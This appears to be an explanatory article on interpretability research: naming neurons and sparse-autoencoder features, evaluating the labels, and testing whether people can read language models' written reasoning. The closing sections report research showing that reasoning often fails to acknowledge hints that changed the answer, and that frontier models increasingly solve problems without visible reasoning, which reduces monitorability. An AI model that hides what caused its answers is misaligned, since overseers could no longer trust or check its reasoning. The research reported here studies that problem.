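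Other new words conveyed human concepts to the model. When Gemma was asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, its answer was nearly always 5 or 7, and it had about a 20 per cent chance of hitting a randomly chosen number within 100 guesses. A new word for variety made its guesses much more diverse. So a new word can control a model, but Hewitt and colleagues didn't test whether people could learn what any of the words meant. They also say that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness. They would judge a word by whether people can use it to get a predictable result.

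In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues then asked models to define such words. One model defined a word trained to stand for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". To check a definition, the researchers put it into a prompt in place of the word and measured whether it had the same effect on the model's answers. The rules stated in the curve experiment could be tested in a similar way, by applying them to new curves.

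Some of the definitions passed this test even though they seemed unrelated to the concept. The researchers call these "machine-only synonyms" because they affect a model in the same way but don't look like synonyms to a person. A definition can therefore describe the model's behaviour correctly and still teach people very little.

### Models as teachers

The grandmasters could only study AlphaZero's lines, not ask why it had rejected their own move. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they could try other moves and see AlphaZero's reply. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models should explain themselves to people through conversation. The models would keep track of what each person already understands and offer explanations without being asked. In the paper's imagined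 example, a chess tutor notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with positional play, then introduces a new concept through puzzles chosen for that player.

This is a proposal, and Kim and colleagues give no results from human learners. They expect it to be hard to evaluate because each person's questions change what the model teaches. It also depends on a cooperative model. For high-stakes uses, where a model might deceive its user, they recommend methods that inspect its internal workings directly. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing part of a model while asking it to explain the effect, then comparing its explanation with the actual change.

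The evidence on machine-written lessons is less encouraging so far. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* tested whether language models could teach people a strategy for choosing the most informative examples to examine. A logic-learning program had already found the strategy, so the language models only had to put it into words. People who read their explanations chose examples no better than people who received no explanations.

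*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) has a design that could help show what makes such teaching work. Participants watch demonstrations of a robot's behavior, such as how far it will go to avoid mud, then take a test in a new environment and get feedback. The control group predicts the robot's path, a second group also has to explain, and a third works with erroneous examples. All three groups get the same demonstrations and test environments, so differences in what they learn can be attributed to the type of exercise.

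## People naming what a single neuron detects

Barnes's labelled network would require a name for each of its parts. Researchers have tried for years to name the parts of real networks, usually one neuron at a time. They run the network over a large collection of texts or pictures and record the number the neuron outputs, called its activation, for each item. They then show someone the ten or twenty items with the highest activations and ask what these have in common. If the items are all about food, they label the neuron a food detector.

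Such a label is based on a very small part of the neuron's behaviour. The person who wrote it hasn't seen the items that activate the neuron only moderately, or the items about food that don't activate it at all, and doesn't know what later layers do with its output.

One label may also be too few, because a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, give the usual explanation, superposition. A network represents more features, such as whether a text is in French or about football, than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features. French text activates the first neuron, recipes activate the second, and football activates both. The texts that activate the first neuron most will then be a mixture of French text and football reports, or only football reports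 if the collection contains no French. *NeuronScope* (2026) notes that forcing a single description on a neuron produces vague generalisations. Researchers therefore also label learned features, which are weighted combinations of neurons, like the concept vectors from AlphaZero.

### One neuron with three convincing labels

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how badly the usual procedure can mislead. They studied a version of BERT whose final layer represents each sentence with 768 numbers, and treated each number as the activation of one neuron. They ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering test, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

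The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and others. The top Wikipedia sentences began with the date of an event, such as a wartime air battle or a band signing a contract. In the top sentences from the novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who had looked at only one collection would have had a clear and convincing label for the neuron.

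To find out how common this was, two annotators looked for a shared pattern in each set of ten sentences. They knew which collection the sentences came from but not how the researchers had chosen them. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, and others the top sentences for a random direction, meaning a combination of all 768 neurons with random weights. The remaining sets contained random sentences.

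| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The annotators found far fewer patterns in the random sentences, so they were not simply imagining patterns. But they found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections. Random directions also produced patterns as often as neurons did, so finding a clear pattern for a neuron is not evidence that the network uses that neuron to represent it.

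An invented network with two neurons shows how this can happen. Each of three collections contains many sentences of two kinds, and similar sentences have similar activations.

| Collection | Kind of sentence | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Questions | The meaning of a song | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Questions | School maths | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Encyclopaedia | Events with a date | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Encyclopaedia | Animals | 0.1 | −0.6 |
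| Novels | Taking something from a pocket | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Novels | Flirting | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The top ten questions for neuron 1 are all about songs, its top ten encyclopaedia sentences all contain dates, and its top ten sentences from novels all involve pockets. Each label seems right because the collection it came from contains none of the sentences that would refute it. An arbitrary combination of neurons is just as easy to label. For example, subtracting neuron 1 from neuron 2 puts school maths first among the questions (0.1), animals first in the encyclopaedia (−0.7) and flirting first in the novels (1.0).

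Bolukbasi and colleagues found both conditions in BERT. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its 768 numbers, so the collections occupied different regions. Sentences with similar meanings also lay close together, so the top ten sentences in any direction were likely to resemble one another. Annotators also added some error. One found an average of 0.56 patterns per set, and another found 1.6.

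Some neurons had a more stable meaning. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs within any one collection, but only 1.9 per cent in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

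*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argued that its results might avoid the illusion because it used a varied collection of text and studied neurons that help predict one particular next word. It accepted that the problem could remain if a neuron's highest activations all came from one kind of text.

### Predicting a neuron's activity from its label

Asking whether a label sounds right only measures how plausible it is. A better test is to use the label to predict the neuron's activity on other texts, then compare the predictions with the real activations.

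Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, did this for every neuron they labelled in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, GPT-4 first saw texts that strongly excited a neuron and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activation on each token (a word or part of a word) of a text. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations:

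r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √(Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²)

where pᵢ is the predicted activation on token i, aᵢ is the real one, and p̄ and ā are their averages. A perfect label scores 1, and a useless one scores about 0.

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the text is "See you Wednesday or Thursday". The predicted activations for the five words are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The neuron responds only to Wednesday, so the real activations are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. The correlation between the two is 60 / √(120 × 80), or 0.61, so the label gets partial credit regardless of whether people find it convincing.

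Scoring a neuron's description applies forward simulation to one neuron instead of the whole model, and it puts human and machine descriptions on the same scale. Bills and colleagues hired contractors to write descriptions, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4's were worse than those written by people, though its summary doesn't give the size of the gap. Most of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly. Atkinson and Feucht give an average score of 0.147 for the neurons in layer 10, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8.

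Language models soon caught up with people at explaining neurons. In 2024 the research group EleutherAI found that the models' explanations were similar to human ones. Atkinson and Feucht describe another method, SASC, whose machine-written explanations of features in BERT scored higher than people's.

A label can score highly and still be seriously wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) point out that the GPT-4 score used only ten texts per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, there is only about a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random texts will, so the label will nearly always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

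Huang and colleagues therefore checked for both kinds of error in 300 labels that had scored at least 0.8. They had a language model write sentences containing things each label covered, to see whether the neuron responded, and they collected text that excited the neuron, to see whether the label covered it. On average, 64 per cent of the phrases a label covered excited the neuron, and the label covered 50 per cent of the phrases that excited it. One neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Another, labelled as detecting colour words, responded to violet and pink but not to magenta.

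The F1 score, which combines these two percentages, averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the original labels contained information about their neurons. But among these 300 labels, a higher GPT-4 score did not go with a higher F1 score (the correlation was −0.1).

### Changing the neuron

Predicting a neuron's activity perfectly doesn't show whether the network uses that neuron. A neuron might respond to every year in a text without affecting what the model writes about years. Huang and colleagues tested this by copying activations from one input to another. If the model reads "The year after 2023 is", it should continue with 2024. They then replace some of its activations with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now output 2001.

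They ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, times and places. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. They changed neurons in groups because many had similar labels. They selected the neurons by the scores of their GPT-4 labels, at random, or by how closely the neurons' activity followed the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, neurons selected by their labels had no more effect than randomly selected ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random ones, but still much less than neurons selected by their activity. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons whose activity followed the concept most closely accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, so the layer did contain the information, but the labels did not identify which neurons held it. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had the expected effect.

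Interventions can also mislead. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model did not use before the edit. Removing a feature may also change nothing even if the model normally uses it, just as erasing a dog's ears from a picture changes nothing if the tail is enough for the model to recognize a dog.

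### Labels for what a feature reads and what it writes

Most recent work labels features found by a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope each feature will have a single meaning, even though the neurons don't. One dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, so language models usually write the labels, mostly by the old method of looking at texts that strongly activate each feature.

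Labels made this way describe what a feature responds to, which can differ from how it affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. It takes both facts to suggest a link to phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

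Researchers tested how well labels describe a feature's effect on a model's output. They strengthened the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then gave a second language model the label and three sets of continuations and asked it to pick the set produced by that feature. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. For one group of features in Google's Gemma 2, the second model picked correctly 49.2 per cent of the time with labels based on texts that activate the feature, and 56.5 per cent of the time with labels based on the words that the feature promotes. Labels based on activating texts were generally better for predicting which inputs would activate a feature. Combining the two sources usually gave the best results on both tests.

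The researchers also compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features, using only labels that had passed both tests. The labels were similar for 41 features and were not clearly related for 13. For the other 46, the output label was either more general than the input label or described a different aspect of the feature.

In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found less agreement. They examined 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both input and output, and the two descriptions had different meanings in 70.7 per cent of cases. The meanings were usually related. For example, one feature responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations such as Malibu and Puglia, and many people would call it a tourism feature. In 7 per cent of cases they found no connection. One feature that responded to "progress" promoted British forms such as "whilst" and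 "enquiry", which nobody would have guessed from the texts that activated it.

Some features have the effect that a simple description predicts. Liu and Deng looked for features whose stored weights linked them to a coherent group of output words. When they removed such a feature while the model processed a text that strongly activated it, the model's score for the word most closely linked to the feature changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model. Removing comparable features without a coherent group of words changed the score by only 0.02 to 0.13. But only about a quarter of the features in two versions of Gemma 2 passed the test for coherence. The others may do things that a list of words cannot describe, such as helping the next layer decide which earlier words to use. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*,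 report that even features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects, and that strengthening one sometimes moves the output in the wrong direction.

Searching for features by label can miss the ones that matter. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) examined features selected because they were connected with how two language models judge summaries. Only 13 per cent of the labels for one model and 11 per cent for the other contained words related to the judging criteria. Many labels were about numbers or code.

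### What human raters do now

In crowdsourced studies, people usually judge whether a label matches the inputs that activate a neuron most. This has the same weakness as the original procedure, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. If the pictures that activate a neuron most all show lizards, raters will approve of the label "lizard", even if the neuron stays inactive for most lizards.

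Oikarinen and colleagues instead ask raters whether a picture contains what the neuron's label names, such as a lizard, and a program correlates their answers with the neuron's activations. Raters only have to judge pictures, which people are good at, rather than the network. This differs from using human-drawn boxes as the correct explanation, because the program checks the label against the neuron's activity.

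Raters on Mechanical Turk were wrong about 13 per cent of the time when judging whether a picture showed a clear concept such as a lizard. This is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 100 of 10,000 pictures contain a lizard, raters will correctly mark 87 of them and wrongly mark 1,287 others. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining several ratings of each picture with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was. They also showed raters more of the pictures that mattered most to the correlation. Together these changes lowered the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

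With language models, people now more often check the machine that does the scoring. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used the same labels to predict when features would activate, and GPT-5-mini matched the people on 97.3 per cent of predictions. The correlation between the resulting scores was lower, at 0.74. The correlation may be more informative, since two judges can agree on most texts just because most texts don't activate the feature. *ScopeSAE* (2026) also uses a language model to score features and human annotators to validate it. In *Many Are My Names* (2026), a machine judged whether strengthening a feature had a particular effect. It agreed with a human annotator on 92 per cent of samples, and a second human agreed with that annotator on 93 per cent.

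These checks justify using a machine in place of a human rater, but a label can be rated highly by both and still be wrong about the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) tested labels more directly. Three annotators read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated the feature. With labels from the best method, they averaged 43.67 correct answers out of 50, while guessing would average 25. The feature's actual activity determined the correct answer, so the test measured how much people could learn about the model from the label.

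A good automatic score also does not always show that a label describes something the network learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss experiments in which, in several settings, labels for features from networks with randomised weights scored about as well as labels for features from trained networks.

### Labels as first hypotheses

Huang and colleagues still think labels are useful for exploring ideas about a model, if people know the labels' error rates before basing decisions on them. Lamsiyah and colleagues also treat a label as a hypothesis. They count a few selected examples as weak support for it, and correct predictions on unseen texts as moderate support. Stronger support comes from testing the label on near misses, such as texts about cookery equipment for a supposed food feature, and from showing that it doesn't fit similar features equally well.

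A rough hypothesis is valuable because it isn't obvious where to start in a large network. If a neuron is labelled "days of the week", the next researcher can test it on "Thursday" and, if it doesn't respond, narrow the label, perhaps to "Wednesday". OpenAI raised its scores this way, by having GPT-4 invent possible counterexamples and revise its descriptions after seeing how the neuron responded. Liu and colleagues improved their input descriptions from 82.1 to 91.4 per cent on a measure of how well a label covers what activates a feature and excludes what doesn't.

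People can also notice things that an automatic procedure misses. OpenAI reported many interesting neurons that GPT-4 failed to understand, and Bills and colleagues credit team members with finding neurons for similes and for breaks in a pattern. The forum post *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that sparse features are valuable because people can inspect them, and proposes training AI assistants to describe a network in claims that people can test.

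A label can be tested only if it is definite enough to be proved wrong. More than 30 per cent of the GPT-4 labels that Huang and colleagues examined contained the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another label was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If that neuron responds to a question mark, we can't tell whether the label was wrong.

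## Readers of a language model's written reasoning

Many current language models write out reasoning before they answer. Given a school maths problem, such a model may restate the question, do some arithmetic, express doubt about the result and check it, all in ordinary English. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. It seems to let anyone read how the model reached its answer, which would be quicker than naming neurons one at a time.

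A language model's written reasoning is more plausibly part of the process that produces its answer than a saliency map is. The model writes one token at a time and calculates each one from the question and everything it has written so far, so the reasoning is an input to the answer. But the text doesn't show the huge calculation behind each token, and the model may use a sentence quite differently from how a person would.

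A reader can therefore fail to identify what caused the model's answer for two reasons. The text may omit the cause, in which case even a perfect reader won't find it, or the text may contain the cause but the reader may pick out the wrong sentence.

### Deleting a sentence and rerunning the model

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence a later one depended on. They took the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote for 15 school maths problems, and split it into sentences. To check whether a target sentence depended on an earlier one, they went through three steps:

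1. They deleted the earlier sentence and kept everything else up to the target.
2. They had the model write the next sentence again, with all randomness switched off, so that any change had to come from the deletion.
3. They had another language model rate how similar in meaning the new sentence was to the original, on a ten-point scale.

A rating of 2 or less meant the target depended on the deleted sentence, and 8 or more meant it didn't. The researchers left out the cases in between. They never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written that sentence again.

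Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed a maths problem and the model's reasoning up to a target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Readers had to choose the one whose removal would make the model write something different. As a hint, they also saw the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the removal. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

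In one problem, Toulouse has twice as many sheep as Charleston, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Seattle has 20. The question is how many they have altogether. Qwen-3 went over these facts and then wrote the target sentence: "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." The marked sentences were:

- A: Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle.
- B: The model will first note down the information.
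- C: Seattle has 20 sheep.
- D: That is straightforward.

Most readers chose A, sensibly, since the multiplication uses the number four. The correct answer was C, because without it Qwen-3 didn't multiply yet and instead wrote that it could find Toulouse's number once it had Charleston's.

Deleting A probably made little difference because the sentence just before the target repeats the same fact. But Seattle's 20 sheep also appear in the problem and in an earlier sentence, and deleting C still changed what came next. A reader could not have worked out this difference between A and C from the arithmetic alone.

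In another item, DeepSeek-R1 correctly works out that 16 glasses cost $64, then writes "Wait, is that right?" The question depended on the opening words, "Okay, let's see." When the researchers deleted those words, the model stated the total without questioning it. Most readers thought the question depended on the sentence that calculated the discounted price.

Readers averaged 29.0 per cent correct, two more correct answers in 50 than guessing would give. Individual scores ranged from 12 to 48 per cent. The standard error of the average is about one point (8.6/√80), so as a group the readers did slightly better than chance on these questions. Neither a scientific background nor more time spent on a question was associated with higher accuracy.

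Readers' accuracy differed greatly between the models. They scored 37.8 per cent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 20.9 per cent on Qwen-3's. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent, so readers of Qwen-3 seem to have shared some wrong idea of how its sentences fit together. Agreement among readers was a weak sign that they were right. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that sentence was correct 40 per cent of the time.

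The study shows that people are bad at predicting what a deletion will do, but it is weaker evidence that they misunderstand how the model reached its answer. Both models solved all 15 problems, and the test concerned the wording of the next sentence, which may not affect the solution. DeepSeek-R1 might well have answered $64 even if it had not expressed doubt. With randomness switched off, a trivial deletion can also make a model write a different sentence that was already almost as likely. A reader who connects "4 multiplied by 20" with "four times as many" has understood the arithmetic, but that answer counts as wrong on the test.

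### Whether the wording shows which steps matter

It would be unfair to blame readers for missing something that the text doesn't reveal. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, examined this with a measure based on the final answer. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, had it finish 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is then

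P(original answer, continuing after the step) − P(original answer, continuing from just before it)

In one geometry problem, the model twice considered that it might have made an error, in two steps that look almost equally important on the page. In one, it wondered about the setup of the problem, which didn't change the probability. In the other, it questioned the coordinates of a point, which led it to a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent.

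Steps that clearly changed the probability by more than ten points were rare, making up 1.8 per cent of the steps in one set of texts from a small model. Du and colleagues had language models, not people, try to find these steps. Because 50 reruns give only an estimate of each probability, even a perfect judge could not get a perfect score. The best judge without special training reached between a ninth and a sixth of the achievable score. Judges trained for the task reached about half of it when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but only 10 to 20 per cent when it ended in a right one.

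The trained judges learned from many marked examples, which ordinary readers don't have. The judges' failure makes it less likely that people could find the information by reading more carefully, though it doesn't prove that the information is missing from the text.

This measure can also miss important steps, because it gives a step a score of zero if the model would have written it anyway, even when the answer logically requires it. A step can therefore matter by Levy and colleagues' test but not by this one, or the other way round, so we can't say which step mattered without specifying what would have happened otherwise.

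Much of the text may also come too late to influence the answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models typically settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning, often in a single step, and that later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Ending the reasoning at that point shortened texts by up to 55 per cent with a negligible effect on performance. Someone who read a careful final check in such a text would naturally but wrongly assume that the answer depended on it.

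*GPO* (2025), which introduced an algorithm for finding critical steps, reports a more encouraging result. Fifty students read a model's reasoning on five problems and chose the most critical of four steps for each. The share who chose the algorithm's step was 44, 68, 88, 76 and 56 per cent. The average was 66 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The students had to judge what mattered for the final answer, which is a more natural question than what the model would write after a deletion.

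However, the study covers only five problems, and it treats the students' agreement with the algorithm as support for the algorithm. That makes human judgement the standard, as in the comparisons of saliency maps with human-drawn boxes. If people and the algorithm both favour steps that look important, they will agree whether or not those steps changed the answer.

### Predicting a model's next answer from its explanation

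Readers may not need to know which sentence mattered if they can predict from the whole text what the model will do next. Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested this with counterfactual simulation in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading models, yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. The models either reasoned before answering or explained their answers afterwards.

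GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is mostly Muslim and that people there don't commonly eat pork. Anyone who believed this would expect GPT-4 to answer "yes" again when asked whether pork belly is hard to find in Casablanca, but it answered "no".

For each explanation, language models wrote a set of related questions like this one. Workers on Mechanical Turk used the explanation to infer the model's answer to each question, or marked the question as one the explanation didn't settle. The researchers then put the questions to the model and calculated two measures.

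Precision is the share of a reader's inferred answers that match the model's real ones. If the explanation lets a reader infer answers to five of ten related questions, and the model gives four of those answers, precision is 80 per cent. Generality measures how varied the questions with inferred answers are, and equals 1 minus their average similarity. One way to measure similarity is by shared words. "Can penguins fly?" and "Can robins fly?" contain three different content words and share one, "fly", so their similarity is 1/3. An explanation that let a reader infer answers to only these two questions would have a generality of 2/3.

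| Model | Precision, reasoning before the answer | Precision, explanation after the answer |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4 | 81.1% | 83.9% |

Guessing would score about 50 per cent. Chen and colleagues had expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise, because the model can use it to reach the answer, but they found no clear difference. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, GPT-4 rather than people inferred the answers, and precision was between 85.2 and 93.0 per cent.

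Generality, measured by shared words, averaged about 0.66 on the yes-or-no questions. It had almost no correlation with precision, so explanations that settled a wider range of questions were about as accurate as narrower ones.

Workers also rated how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012, so explanations rated more plausible were no more accurate as guides to the model. Different raters' plausibility scores correlated at 0.388, so the ratings were noisy but far from random. Precision is noisy too, since each explanation had only a small set of related questions, and this could hide a modest link between plausibility and precision. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make those explanations more accurate.

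The study lacked the comparison that Hase and Bansal had introduced for classifiers, in which people also predict without an explanation. The models answered about 76 per cent of the original questions correctly, so people might have predicted their answers to the related questions nearly as well by choosing the answers they thought were correct. But in a separate check, the researchers made a model explain the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent. People were evidently following the explanations, even when these led them to make wrong predictions.

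### Studies in which self-explanations helped

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, included the missing comparison and reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most came from real records on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes and income. In a typical pair, a model reads a patient's description, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. A predictor then has to say what the model will decide about another patient who differs in one or two details.

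Each predictor answered with and without the explanation. The researchers divided the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raise accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, errors fall from 30 to 21 in every hundred predictions, and the gain is 9/30, or 0.3.

Explanations helped predictors for all 18 models, with gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because some models don't always give the same answer to the same question. The models' reasoning texts also helped when predictors read them instead of explanations written for users. This is good evidence that what models write about their decisions contains information about what they will do.

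To find out where this information comes from, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model that had given the same answer but belonged to another family. Predictors did worse with the replacements in every family. For GPT-5 models the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent, and for Gemma 3 models from 35.0 to 33.2. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

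About nine tenths of the gain remained when another model's explanations replaced the model's own. Predictors apparently learned mostly from the reasons any competent model would give for that answer, much as people in the 1970s experiments could guess the reasons others gave for their own judgements. Such reasons are still useful for prediction, and self-explanations gave a small but consistent extra benefit.

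For individual models, between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The average gain was only 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas of this kind, compared with 42.8 per cent for diabetes.

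All of Mayne and colleagues' predictors were language models, so the study doesn't show that people would benefit. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested people as well as models. Twenty-eight participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanation of the original answer. Seeing the explanation raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

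That is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If the predictions were independent, the difference is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be chance. The paper still counts it as an improvement, and some participants' written comments show that explanations helped. One participant had read that a national programme provides free or reduced-price lunches to eligible students, and applied this directly to the follow-up question. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous. The paper gives this as an example of a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer.

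Language models gained far more from the explanations than people did. The average improvement was about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. These averages cover explanations by three models, while people saw only GPT-4's. Before it saw explanations, the weaker model was right only 40.5 per cent of the time on one kind of yes-or-no question. It could decline to answer, so part of its gain may come from answering more often.

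The language model made the same prediction as people on only about 60 per cent of the questions that people answered. Chen and colleagues had found closer agreement, with GPT-4 matching people's inferences about as well as people matched one another, but they had told their workers to infer only what an explanation implied. Whether a language model can stand in for human readers seems to depend on the task, and a large gain for one does not guarantee a gain for the other.

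### What the text leaves out

To test for omissions, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model answers differently without the hint, they know the hint changed its answer and can check whether the written reasoning acknowledges this. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 12 reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, the rate at which the reasoning acknowledged its influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

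A reader of Seed-1.6-Flash's reasoning would therefore have found no acknowledgement of a known cause in about 60 per cent of these cases. Even someone who understood every sentence could give the wrong reason for the answer. However, the test applies only to planted hints that sway the model, and Mayne and colleagues point out that such hints now do so less often. A model could also pass the test and still omit causes that nobody planted.

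Even when the text mentions a hint, the rest of the reasoning may have little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories in which most people thought the author had behaved badly, and added a hint that the author was not in the wrong. The model said the author was not in the wrong 95 per cent of the time with the hint and 37 per cent without it. Without the hint, 58 per cent of its reasoning texts contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its answer. With the hint, the model still wrote out its reasons, but only 15 per cent of the texts contained such a step.

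Sometimes there is little or no reasoning to read. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this with maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.
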